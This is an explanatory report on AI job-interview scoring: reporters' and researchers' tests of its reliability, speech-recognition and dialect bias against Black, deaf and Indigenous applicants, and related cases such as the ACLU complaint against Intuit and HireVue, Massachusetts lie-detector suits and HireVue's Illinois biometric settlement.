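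Its fairness check used photographs of more than 100,000 people. Average scores barely differed between demographic groups. Openness, for example, ranged only from 0.53 to 0.56. Photographs have no speech or movement, so the check left out much of what the product was supposed to analyze. Similar averages also couldn't rule out the errors that the broadcaster found.

### Answering in German

Reporters took the opposite approach in MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found* (2021), changing something that should matter a great deal and checking whether the scores fell sharply. They advertised a fake job for an office administrator and researcher on two services, Curious Thing and MyInterview, and one of the reporters, Hilke Schellmann, applied.

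Curious Thing interviewed applicants by phone and rated their competence in English and traits such as humility and resilience. Schellmann first answered normally and got 8.5 out of 9 for English. She then answered every question by reading aloud from the German Wikipedia article on psychometrics, and got 6. A second attempt in German also got 6. Rhea and colleagues, whose team included Schellmann, mention that the system also produced English scores for answers in Chinese.

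The drop of 2.5 points shows that the software responded to something, but an employer who sees a 6 can't tell whether the applicant speaks fair English or none at all. Han Xu, a co-founder of Curious Thing, replied that no one had tested the system in German before and called the result an "extremely valuable data point".

MyInterview rated each applicant on the Big Five and calculated how well they matched the traits the employer had chosen. When Schellmann read the same German text, it transcribed her words as English nonsense, beginning "So humidity is desk a beat-up. Sociology, does it iron?" It also produced a personality assessment and a 73% match, which put her in the top half of the people the reporters had asked to apply.

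Clayton Donnelly, a psychologist working with MyInterview, said the algorithm had inferred her personality traits from her voice rather than from what she said. Fred Oswald, a professor of organizational psychology at Rice University, told the magazine that employers can't use intonation as data for hiring. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, too, the voice was the least useful part of the recording.

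Another possible explanation is that 73% was an ordinary result, since a statistical model that can't interpret a transcript often gives a score close to the average. The article reports no MyInterview score for Schellmann's answers in English, so we can't tell whether speaking German lowered her score. Either way, the software should have flagged the nonsense transcript instead of scoring it, and that matters for applicants with bad phone lines or accents that speech recognition handles poorly.

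Schellmann told Welcome to the Jungle (*Hilke Schellmann exposes the flaws in AI that control your next job*) that her tests weren't "exactly comprehensive or academic". A few attempts by one applicant are enough to prove that a high score doesn't require comprehensible English, but too few to measure how often the software misjudges people who answer in good faith.

### Testing scores on new interviews

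Testing personality scores from interviews requires many interviews and an independent measure of each person. Hickman and colleagues collected mock interviews from 1,073 people in three groups: 324 online workers and two groups of 432 and 317 students. Each group answered different questions. At least three trained raters judged every video, and 841 participants also provided usable personality questionnaires about themselves.

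The team measured the words, acoustic features and facial movements in each interview and used them to fit two sets of models, one to predict the raters' marks and one to predict people's own answers. They tested each model on people it hadn't been trained on, first within the same group and then in the other groups, where the questions were new. Another 99 students took the same interview twice, 16 days apart on average.

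| Average correlation across the five traits | Models of raters' marks | Models of self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| With the marks they were built to predict, same group | .40 | .12 |
| The same, in groups with new questions | .37 | .07 |
| Between one person's scores in two interviews | .50 | .46 |

Because the average correlation fell only from .40 to .37, the team concluded that vendors may be justified in letting employers write their own questions. However, the correlations varied widely by trait. On new questions, the correlation for extraversion was .64, higher than would be expected from a single human rater. For emotional stability, models built from the online workers' interviews reached only .18.

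In all three groups, people got higher extraversion scores if they said more, spoke louder and faster, and varied more in how strongly they smiled. These cues made extraversion easy to score, but some of them are also easy to distort. For example, an applicant can sound louder by moving closer to the microphone.

The models that predicted self-reports had almost no success with new questions. Human raters' scores also correlated weakly with self-reports, averaging just .09 for conscientiousness and .33 even for extraversion. A short interview seems to reveal a fair amount about the impression someone makes but very little about how they see themselves. Employers who buy a "conscientiousness" score should know that it estimates how conscientious a candidate seems to others.

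The retest correlations are far below the .90 that Rhea and colleagues cite as the minimum for decisions about individuals. Some of the inconsistency may come from the students, who may have been less nervous the second time or told different stories. A retest includes this source of change as well as the software, while a perturbation test isolates the software by holding the person's behavior fixed. Human interviews also have low retest correlations. Hickman and colleagues cite a study of 2,060 people whose interviews a year apart correlated at only .26 to .35, though a year is much longer than the gap between the students' interviews. Personality questionnaires have reached retest correlations of .63 to .83 over six years.

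In standard test theory, a score's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability, so a reliability of .46 allows a correlation of up to .68. The self-report models' correlations were far below that limit, so inconsistency alone can't explain their failure. The clearest example is their emotional stability scores, which were fairly consistent between the two interviews (.76) but correlated at only .10 with what people in new groups said about themselves. The models must have been measuring something that stays much the same for two weeks but has little to do with emotional stability, perhaps a quality of the voice.

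Scores with the same name can also measure different things. Using models built from different groups' interviews, the researchers compared one model's score for a student's first interview with another model's score for the same student's second. For models built on raters' marks, the scores agreed at .66 for extraversion but only .05 for emotional stability, so two vendors could rank the same applicants on emotional stability in almost unrelated orders.

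Hickman and colleagues had no data on job performance, but they had students' grades and test scores. Conscientious people usually get better grades. The correlation between predicted conscientiousness and college grades ranged from −.05 to .11, depending on the model and the group, and the correlation with scores on the ACT, a college entrance test, ranged from .09 to .22. The researchers said employers would need evidence about outcomes such as performance and turnover to justify using such software. They also warned that results for one system don't apply to another, so their findings can't be used to judge Retorio or MyInterview.

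### From personality models to language models

The 2021 paper advised developers to measure qualities that are visible in an interview and relevant to work, and noted that cognitive ability tends to predict job performance better than broad personality traits do. Three members of the team, Hickman, Tay and Woo, later examined the reliability, validity and bias of cognitive ability scores from automated interviews in *Are automated video interviews smart enough?* (2025).

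Other researchers have used general-purpose language models as raters. *Can large language models assess personality from asynchronous video interviews?* (2025) evaluated the validity, reliability and fairness of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with data from 685 people. Reliability needs particular attention because a language model usually generates its answers partly at random, and rewording its instructions can change the score. The models that Hickman and colleagues built always give the same score to the same measurements. Testers of language models should therefore submit the same transcript several times before changing it, or they might mistake random variation for the effect of an applicant's accent or name.

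*Cross-Protocol Personality Assessment with LLMs* (2026) studies language models' personality scores across different interview protocols. Hickman and colleagues addressed a similar problem by changing the questions. Zhang and colleagues' study can't show how such changes affect their models' scores, because everyone in it answered the same questions. Both projects use human ratings as the standard, so closer agreement would make a language model a better substitute for the raters but not necessarily a better predictor of job performance.

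## The deaf applicant's complaint against Intuit and HireVue

HireVue's current software scores only the transcript of an interview, but the transcript still depends on the applicant's voice. On March 19, 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), its Colorado branch, the legal nonprofit Public Justice (2025) and a law firm filed a complaint with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The groups represent D.K., a Pawnee woman who is Deaf (the capital letter signals identification with Deaf culture). Intuit, a financial software company, had turned her down for a promotion after a HireVue interview. The complaint is based largely on the transcript's dependence on voice.

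### D.K.'s application

Most of what is publicly known about the application comes from the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination*, so it is D.K.'s side of the story. She speaks English with a deaf accent and also uses American Sign Language. In late 2019 she began working for Intuit during tax seasons, answering TurboTax customers' questions. Customers rated her well, but software that checked how closely employees followed a script on calls gave her a low score. She and her manager worked out that the software was failing to recognize some of her words and counting them as departures from the script. Intuit left the measure uncorrected and moved her from phone calls to written chat.

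In 2021 Intuit promoted her to tax expert lead, a job advising a team of about 400 associates, and it paid her a bonus every year. She joined the company's accessibility team in 2023 and warned its chair that HireVue interviews might exclude disabled applicants, but she never heard that anything was done. Her manager, who was on the hiring team, encouraged her to apply for the next job up, seasonal manager, and she did in spring 2024.

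Intuit invited her to a HireVue interview on June 21. She asked for a human captioner to type the recorded interviewer's words in real time. Intuit replied that HireVue's software had subtitles she could turn on. When she started the interview, she found no such option, so she relied on Google Chrome's automatic captions, which made mistakes with complicated words. The complaint is not quite consistent here, because another passage alleges only that parts of the audio lacked subtitles. *I Should Not Have to Fight for Fair Treatment in the Workplace* (D.K., 2025) also describes the subtitles as incomplete.

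D.K. answered about a dozen questions on video, mostly about management problems such as an employee who arrives late. She received an automated rejection on August 13. Six weeks later she got emailed advice to give "more concise and direct answers", to project confidence and to "practice active listening". She had asked for better captions so that she could follow the questions, and she found the advice about listening deeply offensive.

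The ACLU's two main claims under federal and Colorado law are that Intuit refused a reasonable accommodation and that HireVue's technology tends to screen out deaf and Indigenous applicants. The ACLU says speech recognition transcribes these applicants' speech poorly and another program then scores the faulty transcript. Because HireVue was not D.K.'s employer, the ACLU argues that the company acted as an employment agency and as Intuit's agent, and that it aided Intuit's discrimination.

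### What the companies dispute

HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that the complaint relied on a wrong assumption and said "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment." Intuit called the allegations "entirely without merit" and said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

Friedman's denial is plausible, because many HireVue customers have used the platform only to record interviews. The complaint describes what HireVue's software can do but contains no direct evidence that it scored D.K. She inferred from the feedback email's return address and generic wording that automated analysis had produced the advice, but an Intuit employee could have taken the same phrases from a template. D.K. requested her personnel file in October 2024, and Intuit had given her only minimal documents by the time the ACLU filed the complaint. HireVue's records should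 show whether its software scored her, so an investigator could probably settle this quickly.

If Friedman is right, the claim about automated scoring mostly fails, but the claim about captions doesn't. An applicant who misunderstands a question because of a bad caption may give an answer that misses the point, and a human reviewer would mark it down too. Intuit's general statement about accommodations doesn't address the allegation that D.K. asked for a human captioner and didn't get one. Her account of the trouble with the script-checking software doesn't depend on HireVue either, and if it is accurate, Intuit had known for years that speech recognition could misjudge her work.

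Neither agency appears to have published a finding, and no ruling or settlement appears to be public. Federal law bars the EEOC from making charges public, so the case could have progressed or ended without an announcement. HR Dive reported that the EEOC had withdrawn its guidance on AI and workplace discrimination after executive orders by President Trump, although the discrimination laws still applied.

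In October 2026 the ACLU (2026) filed a complaint in California against another vendor, Criteria Corporation. The ACLU mainly objects to a test in which applicants match facial expressions to emotions, which it considers too similar to diagnostic tests for autism. It also objects to Criteria's AI video interviews, arguing that such technology can work less well for disabled applicants and people with accents.

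### How a transcript loses an answer

When HireVue stopped scoring tone and pauses, it removed one way for an applicant's voice to lower their score. But software still has to transcribe the spoken answer before the model can score it. If the software transcribes an answer incorrectly because of the applicant's accent, the model scores words the applicant didn't say.

The standard measure of these mistakes is the word error rate, which Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, define as follows:

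Word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substitutions (wrong words), D the number of deletions (missing words), I the number of insertions (added words), and N the number of words the person said.

Suppose an applicant explains how to deal with an employee who was late:

> I would talk to her in private and ask why she was late. Then we would agree on a plan.

The software produces this transcript:

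> I would took her in pirate and as white she was let when we would a green on a plant.

| Error | Words affected | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | talk/took, private/pirate, ask/as, why/white, late/let, then/when, agree/green, plan/plant | 8 |
| Deletion | to | 1 |
| Insertion | a (before "green") | 1 |

The answer has 20 words, so the word error rate is (8 + 1 + 1) / 20, or 50%. The software got 11 words right, but these were words like "I", "would", "her" and "she". The applicant proposed a private conversation, a question about the cause and an agreed plan, and none of these appears in the transcript. HireVue's model would probably give this answer a communication score near the bottom.

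A low error rate can hide a serious mistake too. If the only error were "wouldn't" for the first "would", the rate would be 5%, but the applicant would seem to refuse to talk to the employee. Writing "the plan" for "a plan" would also give 5%, but would do no harm. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) raises the same concern about policing and healthcare, where one wrong word could have serious consequences. *Addressing Pitfalls in Auditing Practices of Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses the speech of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, to examine how audits should deal with such problems.

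Some mistakes are also hard to spot because the transcript reads well. Speech recognition software often uses context to guess an unclear word. A hard-of-hearing man interviewed for *EvolveCaptions* (Wu and Jain, 2025) said captions sometimes changed a word "because it doesn't fit the context". A fluent sentence with the wrong meaning might therefore never reach HireVue's human reviewers.

### Error rates for Black and deaf speakers

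In the best-known study of racial gaps in speech recognition, from 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on 19.8 hours of recordings of 73 Black and 42 white speakers, matched by age and gender. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. About 20% of the Black speakers' audio snippets were incomprehensible to the software, compared with 2% of the white speakers', according to Biometric Update's *Researchers find major demographic differences in speech recognition accuracy*. The gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, so the researchers attributed it mainly to the part of the software that processes sound, rather than to differences in vocabulary or grammar.

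Deaf speakers faced a much larger gap. In *Quantification of Automatic Speech Recognition System Performance*, Zhao, Choi and colleagues (2025) ran 850 recordings from 24 deaf or hard-of-hearing people and nine hearing people through systems from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI.

| Speakers | Average word error rate |
|---|---|
| Hearing | 5.0% |
| Deaf or hard of hearing, all | 52.6% |
| – highly intelligible speech | 9.5% |
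| – moderately intelligible speech | 46.6% |
| – speech of low intelligibility | 85.9% |
| – communicate by speech only | 19.7% |
| – communicate by speech and sign | 51.5% |
| – communicate mainly by sign | 70.2% |

The ACLU cites the overall average in its complaint, writing that the systems get every other word wrong. That figure may not apply to D.K., because the error rate depends heavily on how intelligible the speaker is. She handled customers' phone calls successfully, which suggests that people understand her fairly well, yet Intuit's software failed to recognize some of her words. An automatic transcript of her HireVue interview, checked against the recording, would be far better evidence than any group average.

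Recent results for deaf speakers are sparse. Wu and Jain had 12 deaf or hard-of-hearing people read scripts aloud to Whisper-base, a small version of OpenAI's speech recognition model, and the median word error rate was 49.5%. Hearing partners corrected the captions, the speakers recorded short sentences containing the corrected words, and the team retrained the model separately for each speaker. After four rounds and about five minutes of extra recordings per person, the median fell to 34.5%. An employer could offer something similar to a long-serving employee such as D.K., but about a third of the words would still be wrong. Wu and Jain chose Whisper-base because it was small enough to retrain during a session, so their figures are a poor guide to the best systems of 2026.

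The racial gap may have narrowed in some products. HireVue's own error rates for racial groups differ by no more than three percentage points, a much smaller spread than Koenecke's team found. But *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), an independent study, found that Black speakers had the highest word error rate of any ethnic group in all nine models tested.

*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) examined two features of the dialect in 10,036 utterances by 223 African American speakers. The features were dropping a final consonant, as in "tes'" for "test", and omitting "is" or "are", as in "She happy". Dropping a consonant mostly affected the transcription of that word, while omitting the verb did more to raise the error rate of the whole utterance. Larger or better-trained versions of a model made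 fewer mistakes overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature. The study included no white speakers, so it can't be used to measure the current racial gap.

Progress on other accents has been uneven. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets, mostly of people who speak English as a second language. In each dataset, they compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest error rate. The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight. This comparison overstates the disadvantage of a typical accented speaker, but it is useful for checking whether some accents still lag as systems improve.

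The ACLU's claim about Indigenous speakers has less evidence behind it. Scott and colleagues found average error rates of 21% for Yakama speakers in Washington State, 20% for African American speakers and 15% for white speakers. They tested the systems in 2022 with only four people in each group, all reading from word lists, so the results may not apply to a Pawnee woman answering interview questions in 2024.

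A higher transcription error rate doesn't always lower an interview score, because HireVue's model scores the answer as a whole and a few wrong words may barely matter. Any harm from transcription errors would also show up in the final scores, and DCI's New York audits found few large gaps between racial groups in those scores. The case that bad transcripts keep people from getting jobs is stronger for deaf applicants, because transcription error rates can be many times higher for them than for hearing people, and the audits don't treat them as a separate group.

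### How language models judge dialect

An accurate transcript preserves an applicant's grammar and word choice, and the language model that scores it may react to those as well. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. They adapted the matched-guise experiment from linguistics, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects or languages and judge the speakers' character. Hofmann and colleagues replaced the listeners with language models and the recordings with text.

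They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into standard American English. In one pair, "they be feelin too real" becomes "they feel too real". They placed each tweet in a sentence such as "A person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability the model assigned to various next words. For the employment test, these words were the names of occupations. The prompts never mentioned race, so any difference within a pair had to come from the dialect. They also tested 2,000 unpaired tweets in each dialect, which were more realistic but differed in topic. The results were similar overall.

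For the paired tweets, each occupation's score is the average, over all pairs, of

log (probability after African American English / probability after standard English)

If a model gave "cook" a probability of 2% after the first version and 1% after the second, that pair would contribute log 2, or about 0.69. A score of zero means the dialect made no difference.

The team tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The average score across occupations was −0.046, meaning the models assigned a typical job about 4% lower probability for someone who wrote in African American English. The kind of job mattered more, with the models linking the dialect most strongly to jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and least to psychologist, professor and economist. Each 0.1 increase in an occupation's score went with a drop of about 0.8 points in its prestige on a nine-point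 scale. The pattern is clear, but the scores explained only 19% of the variation in prestige, partly because the models also associated the dialect with music and entertainment.

Larger models processed African American English better but had stronger negative associations with its speakers. Training with human feedback made GPT-3.5 more positive than its predecessor when a prompt explicitly mentioned Black people, but it had no clear effect on the associations with the dialect.

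The ACLU cites this study because HireVue built its scoring model from RoBERTa. The study shows that RoBERTa had the prejudice before HireVue adapted it, but not that the finished product has it, since HireVue's own training penalized large gaps between groups. Transcripts also contain fewer signs of dialect than tweets, since speech recognition will usually write "feeling" even if the speaker says "feelin". It may even insert a missing "is", a transcription error that could protect the applicant from a model that penalizes dialect.

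Newer models still have this problem. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, between January and March 2026. Newer versions have since replaced both. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about 15 short self-introductions, each written in both dialects with the same content. On average, the models judged the writer hireable 30 percentage points less often when the text was in African American English. All 19 models showed a difference in this direction, and it was statistically significant for 14. Törnberg wrote the dialect versions by applying a list of known features, so they may contain more dialect than most people use in an interview, and the effect on real applicants could be smaller.

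When Törnberg changed only the person's name, all 19 models rated people with typically Black names as more hireable than people with typically white names, by about three percentage points on average. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that auditors most often look for. An auditor who tested a hiring tool only by swapping names could conclude that it was fair to Black applicants, or even favored them, and miss a much larger penalty for dialect.

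Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, also found dialect bias in judgments about housing, for both Nigerian varieties of English and African American English. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that models show this bias when they rate texts one at a time, and show more of it when they compare texts directly. This matters to employers who ask a model to rank applicants. The paper suggests further training to make models treat equivalent texts alike, whatever the dialect.

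HireVue or an outside auditor could test the interview software itself by submitting the same answers in two dialects. For deaf applicants, the tester would score each recorded answer twice, once from a careful human transcript and once from the automatic one. The difference would show how much the transcription errors lowered the applicant's score.

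## Lie-detector and biometric lawsuits over AI interviews

To win her claim about automated scoring, D.K. would have to show that HireVue's software scored her interview and that it tends to screen out deaf or Indigenous applicants. Other applicants have sued under two laws that require neither. Massachusetts bans lie detector tests in hiring, and the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008 restricts the collection of biometric data. Both laws predate employers' use of software to score video interviews. Both allow class actions and set minimum damages for each violation, and applicants don't have to prove that a bad score cost them the job.

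### What Massachusetts counts as a lie detector

The *Second Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023), filed for rejected applicant Brendan Baker against the pharmacy chain CVS, quotes the Massachusetts statute's definition of a lie detector test. The test can use a polygraph or "any other device, mechanism, instrument or written examination". It qualifies if someone runs it, or relies on its results, while "purporting to assist in" catching lies, confirming that a person is telling the truth, or giving a "diagnostic opinion" about their honesty.

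Because of the word "purporting", an employer who screens applicants with a lie detector test breaks the law whether or not the test works, so a judge has no reason to ask how accurate it is.

Employers and their agents may not give applicants such a test or ask them to take one. Every job application in the state must also carry a printed notice that lie detector tests are illegal as a condition of employment. This applies even to employers that don't test anyone. People harmed can sue for at least $500 per violation.

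Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, reports in *When Is AI Use in Massachusetts Illegal Lie Detection?* that applicants' lawyers have filed dozens of class actions arguing that AI interviews are lie detectors. The defendants include retailers, beverage companies and defense contractors.

### Baker v. CVS

Baker applied for a supply chain job at CVS in January 2021, took a HireVue interview and wasn't hired. He alleged that the interview was a lie detector test, that he would have refused it if CVS had told him so, and that the application form lacked the required notice.

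Baker's argument depended partly on the interview questions. HireVue's customers could ask applicants what integrity meant to them, or whether they would report a coworker who falsified records. This is weak evidence, because Baker didn't allege that CVS had asked him any of these questions, and a human interviewer could ask all of them without testing whether the answers were true.

HireVue's marketing helped the plaintiff more. The company had written that video interviewing could "provide the ability to scale your lie detection, screen out embellishers". Its description of conscientiousness included an "innate sense of integrity and honor", and one of its patents listed honesty among more than 20 qualities an interview might assess. The sentence about lie detection is damaging, although HireVue may have meant that recruiters could watch more applicants on video, not that software would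 catch liars. A score for integrity comes closer to what the statute calls a "diagnostic opinion" about honesty.

Baker also alleged that HireVue sent interview videos to software from Affectiva, an emotion recognition company. The software looked for expressions such as fear, contempt and smirks. To connect the software with lying, his lawyers cited academic research and Jury Lab, a different company that had used Affectiva's technology in a product for the legal profession. They cited slides from a 2016 developer event, held more than four years before Baker's interview, to show that HireVue used Affectiva. By January 2021 HireVue was phasing out facial analysis, so the software may not have analyzed Baker's face.

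The larger of his two proposed classes included everyone who had applied for a CVS job in Massachusetts, whether or not they had taken a HireVue interview, because none of them had received the notice. If 10,000 people had applied, the minimum damages for the missing notice alone would have been $5 million. CVS could have avoided that part of the case by adding two sentences to its application form, without changing its interviews.

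The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2024) ruled in *Baker v. CVS Health Corp* on February 16, 2024, and the suit continued. Employers' lawyers saw the decision mainly as a warning about the notice, as Johnston (2025) does in *Compliance Check*. In July 2024, CVS and Baker told the court that they had reached a tentative settlement. Legal Dive (2024) reported that the filing disclosed neither the payment nor any change in CVS's practices. The settlement left open whether a HireVue interview is a lie detector test.

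### Capability and purpose

The next important ruling came in a suit by Mozart Saint Cyr, who had applied to JPMorgan Chase in 2023 and 2024. He too had taken a HireVue interview, and he argued that its software could evaluate integrity, among other traits. On October 22, 2025, Judge Brian Murphy dismissed the lie detector claim.

Murphy's reasoning, which Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly's *Employment* (2025) reprints at length, distinguishes what a tool can do from what an employer uses it for. Any device or written test could be a lie detector if someone used it as one. In his example, an employer who gives applicants an IQ test because it believes people with certain IQs are deceitful would probably violate the statute, "notwithstanding the apparent silliness of that usage". An employer who gives the same test to find good problem solvers does not violate it.

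HireVue's claims about lie detection therefore mattered only if they made it plausible that JPMorgan had bought the software to detect lies. Murphy thought they did not, because HireVue developed its scoring criteria with each employer, and an employer could use the scores for many lawful purposes. Saint Cyr had alleged that JPMorgan used the interviews but had not said specifically why.

The ruling avoids an absurd result, since a law that covered every tool capable of exposing a lie would also cover an ordinary reference check by email. But it puts applicants in a difficult position, because Saint Cyr had to allege the bank's purpose before he could demand evidence of it. JPMorgan and HireVue would have agreed on the scoring criteria in private, and an applicant usually sees documents recording such criteria only after a judge lets the case proceed.

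Murphy also said little about the "diagnostic opinion" part of the definition, at least in the published extracts. A bank might ask for an integrity score because it wants tellers who won't steal. It may not care whether the applicant told the truth in the interview, but it is still using software to form an opinion about the applicant's honesty. An applicant who could show that an employer chose such a score would have a stronger case than Saint Cyr did.

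According to Fisher Phillips, Saint Cyr alleged that the platform analyzed his tone and facial cues, but HireVue had been saying since March 2022 that its AI did neither. The judge didn't need to resolve this conflict, because judges deciding whether to dismiss a suit at this stage usually assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and ask whether they would amount to a violation. The ruling is therefore not evidence that HireVue's software analyzed anyone's voice or face in 2023.

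### Later rulings in Massachusetts

Two decisions from February 2026 suggest which lie-detector claims courts may let proceed. On February 5, a judge dismissed a suit against AT&T by an applicant who argued that an instruction to answer an assessment honestly made it a lie detector test (Manganis, 2026, *AT&T Wins Toss Of Job-Seeker's 'Lie Detector' Claims*). On February 18, Judge William Young let Justin Korn's suit against Amazon go forward (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Amazon Unable to Slip Job-Seeker's Lie Detector AI Claims*).

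Korn's case is about a questionnaire, Amazon's Workstyle Assessment, rather than a recorded interview. Applicants rated statements about planning, persistence, reliability and emotional awareness, according to The Employer Handbook's *Is Your Hiring Assessment a Lie Detector in Disguise?*, a lawyer's post that describes the same facts without naming Amazon. The employer allegedly told them that it used mechanisms to detect suspicious responses. Korn alleged that Amazon was looking for plagiarism, fabrications and outside help, and that the result could affect future applications.

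Young's decision is compatible with Murphy's. Saint Cyr had to infer JPMorgan's purpose from a vendor's description of its product, whereas Korn could cite what Amazon itself had told applicants. AT&T had only asked people to be honest, without telling them that it would check.

Amazon can still reasonably argue that although copying a friend's answer is cheating, software that catches it detects where the answer came from, not whether the person believes it. That argument is harder to make about a search for "fabrications". Young ruled only that the allegations plausibly fit the statute, so Korn still has to prove them.

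Both law-firm articles advise employers to be careful with their wording. Fisher Phillips recommends avoiding vendors that promise "honesty scoring" or "deception detection" and asking existing vendors to change such language. This is sensible legal advice, and it may stop some employers from buying lie detectors. But a vendor could delete the phrase without changing the software, which would leave applicants with less evidence of what it was for.

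Claims about the missing notice face a different obstacle. Federal courts can hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury, and Murphy held that Saint Cyr had none once the lie detector claim failed. He sent the notice claim back to state court, where that rule doesn't apply. But Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly (2025) reported in December that Judge Barry-Smith had dismissed a suit over a missing notice. Joshua Robbins, an employment lawyer in Boston, told the paper that the ruling contradicted the plain language of the statute and that employers "may feel emboldened" to leave the notice out. If other judges follow Barry-Smith, large classes of the kind Baker proposed will be much harder to assemble.

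Saint Cyr appealed. The First Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for Massachusetts and its neighbors, heard the case on July 28, 2026. Cullen (2026) reported in *1st Circ. Skeptical That JPMorgan AI Tool Broke Mass. Law* that the judges appeared doubtful that JPMorgan's tool was the kind of test the law bans. The court does not appear to have published a decision. Its interpretation of the law would bind federal trial judges such as Young, but Massachusetts's highest court has the final word on what a state law means.

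### What BIPA protects and requires

In Massachusetts, the applicants sued employers. In Illinois they sued HireVue itself, because BIPA applies to any private company that collects biometric data.

The act covers a fixed list of "biometric identifiers": retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. It also covers information based on these identifiers that a company uses to identify someone. A scan of face geometry measures the shape of the face, for example the distances between its features. A voiceprint usually means a set of measurements distinctive enough to recognize a speaker, such as a bank might use to check that a caller is the account holder. BIPA doesn't define either term, which has caused much of the argument.

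The first complaint against HireVue, the *Class Action Complaint* (Gerbie, Kingsbury and Heldut, 2022), sets out the main rules. Before a company collects a biometric identifier, it must:

- tell the person in writing that it is collecting or storing the identifier;
- tell them in writing the specific purpose and how long it will keep the identifier;
- get a written release from them.

The company must also publish a schedule for keeping and destroying the data. In most cases it needs consent to share the data, and it may not sell the data or profit from it. A person can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one.

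An interview company could meet the consent rule with one signed page. Applicants who need the job may feel unable to refuse, but they would at least learn that software would scan their faces. Many people who interviewed through HireVue in 2019 probably didn't know that.

### Deyerler v. HireVue

Kristen Deyerler took a HireVue interview in September 2019 for a job with Varsity Tutors. On January 27, 2022, she sued HireVue in Cook County, alleging that it had scanned her face geometry to produce a score without telling her or getting her written consent. Her original complaint covered only faces. The case moved to federal court, other applicants joined, and by the end it also covered voices.

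HireVue asked the court to dismiss the suit, but the court mostly refused on February 26, 2024, according to a summary by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. HireVue had argued that an Illinois court had no authority over it because it had no meaningful presence in the state and had developed the software elsewhere. The court disagreed because HireVue had allegedly sold the software to at least one company based in Illinois and used it on at least one plaintiff there.

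HireVue's main argument was that its scans weren't biometric identifiers because it didn't use them to identify anyone. EPIC had disputed a similar argument in its 2019 complaint. The argument has some force, since the statute's term is "identifier" and measuring a smile doesn't reveal whose it is. But the statute explicitly names scans of face geometry, and the court held that alleging such a scan was enough.

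A company's purpose matters in different ways under the two laws. JPMorgan won because Saint Cyr couldn't show why it had used the software. In the HireVue case, the court ruled against the company at this stage without requiring any showing that it had used the scans to identify people. BIPA requires a company to disclose its purpose and to get consent even if that purpose is harmless.

The same reasoning applies less clearly to voices. "Scan of face geometry" describes a kind of measurement, while "voiceprint", like "fingerprint", suggests something that identifies a person. HireVue said it had measured tone and pauses. Thousands of people pause for about the same length of time, so a few such measurements might not amount to a voiceprint. A voice embedding can carry enough detail to tell speakers apart, so it would be easier to bring under the act. A transcript alone is neither a voiceprint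 nor a face scan, so HireVue's current method of scoring only the words gives applicants much less to sue over.

The court also rejected the argument that a newer Illinois law on AI video interviews had displaced BIPA, and held that companies must obey both. HireVue did defeat one claim, Deyerler's accusation that it had profited from biometric data. The court agreed that selling software isn't the same as selling the data the software collects.

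In November 2025 Judge Jeremy Daniel refused to dismiss a revised complaint alleging that HireVue had collected facial and voice information. This allowed the voice allegations to proceed, but the parties jointly ended the federal case on January 20, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026). The court never decided at trial whether HireVue had collected anyone's voiceprint.

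### The $3.75 million settlement

The dispute seems to have continued in state court. On June 25, 2026, a court in Lake County, Illinois, preliminarily approved a $3.75 million settlement between HireVue and a class of applicants. Open Class Actions' *HireVue $3.75M BIPA Settlement* (2026) lists the start of the class period as January 27, 2017, exactly five years before Deyerler filed her complaint. The class has three representatives, the same as the number of applicants who dropped the federal suit.

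The class includes people who were in Illinois when they completed an interview that used one of the models alleged to have analyzed facial or vocal characteristics. The class period ends on June 25, 2026, the date of preliminary approval, but HireVue says it retired the last of these models more than three years earlier. The settlement administrator used HireVue's records to identify and email people whose interviews had probably used the models. For some, the email may have been the first sign that software had analyzed their face or voice.

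Each valid claimant would get an equal share, estimated at $150. The lawyers may ask for up to a third of the fund, or $1.25 million, and the three representatives for up to $6,000 each. That would leave about $2.48 million before expenses and administrative costs, enough to pay at most about 16,500 people $150 each. If more people filed valid claims, each would get less.

The estimated payment is 15% of the $1,000 that BIPA allows for a single negligent violation. Settlements are normally discounted because the applicants might have lost at trial and received nothing. HireVue denies that it collected biometric data covered by BIPA or broke the law, and no court has found that it did. The insurer Lemonade also settled a BIPA suit over videos in which customers described their claims.

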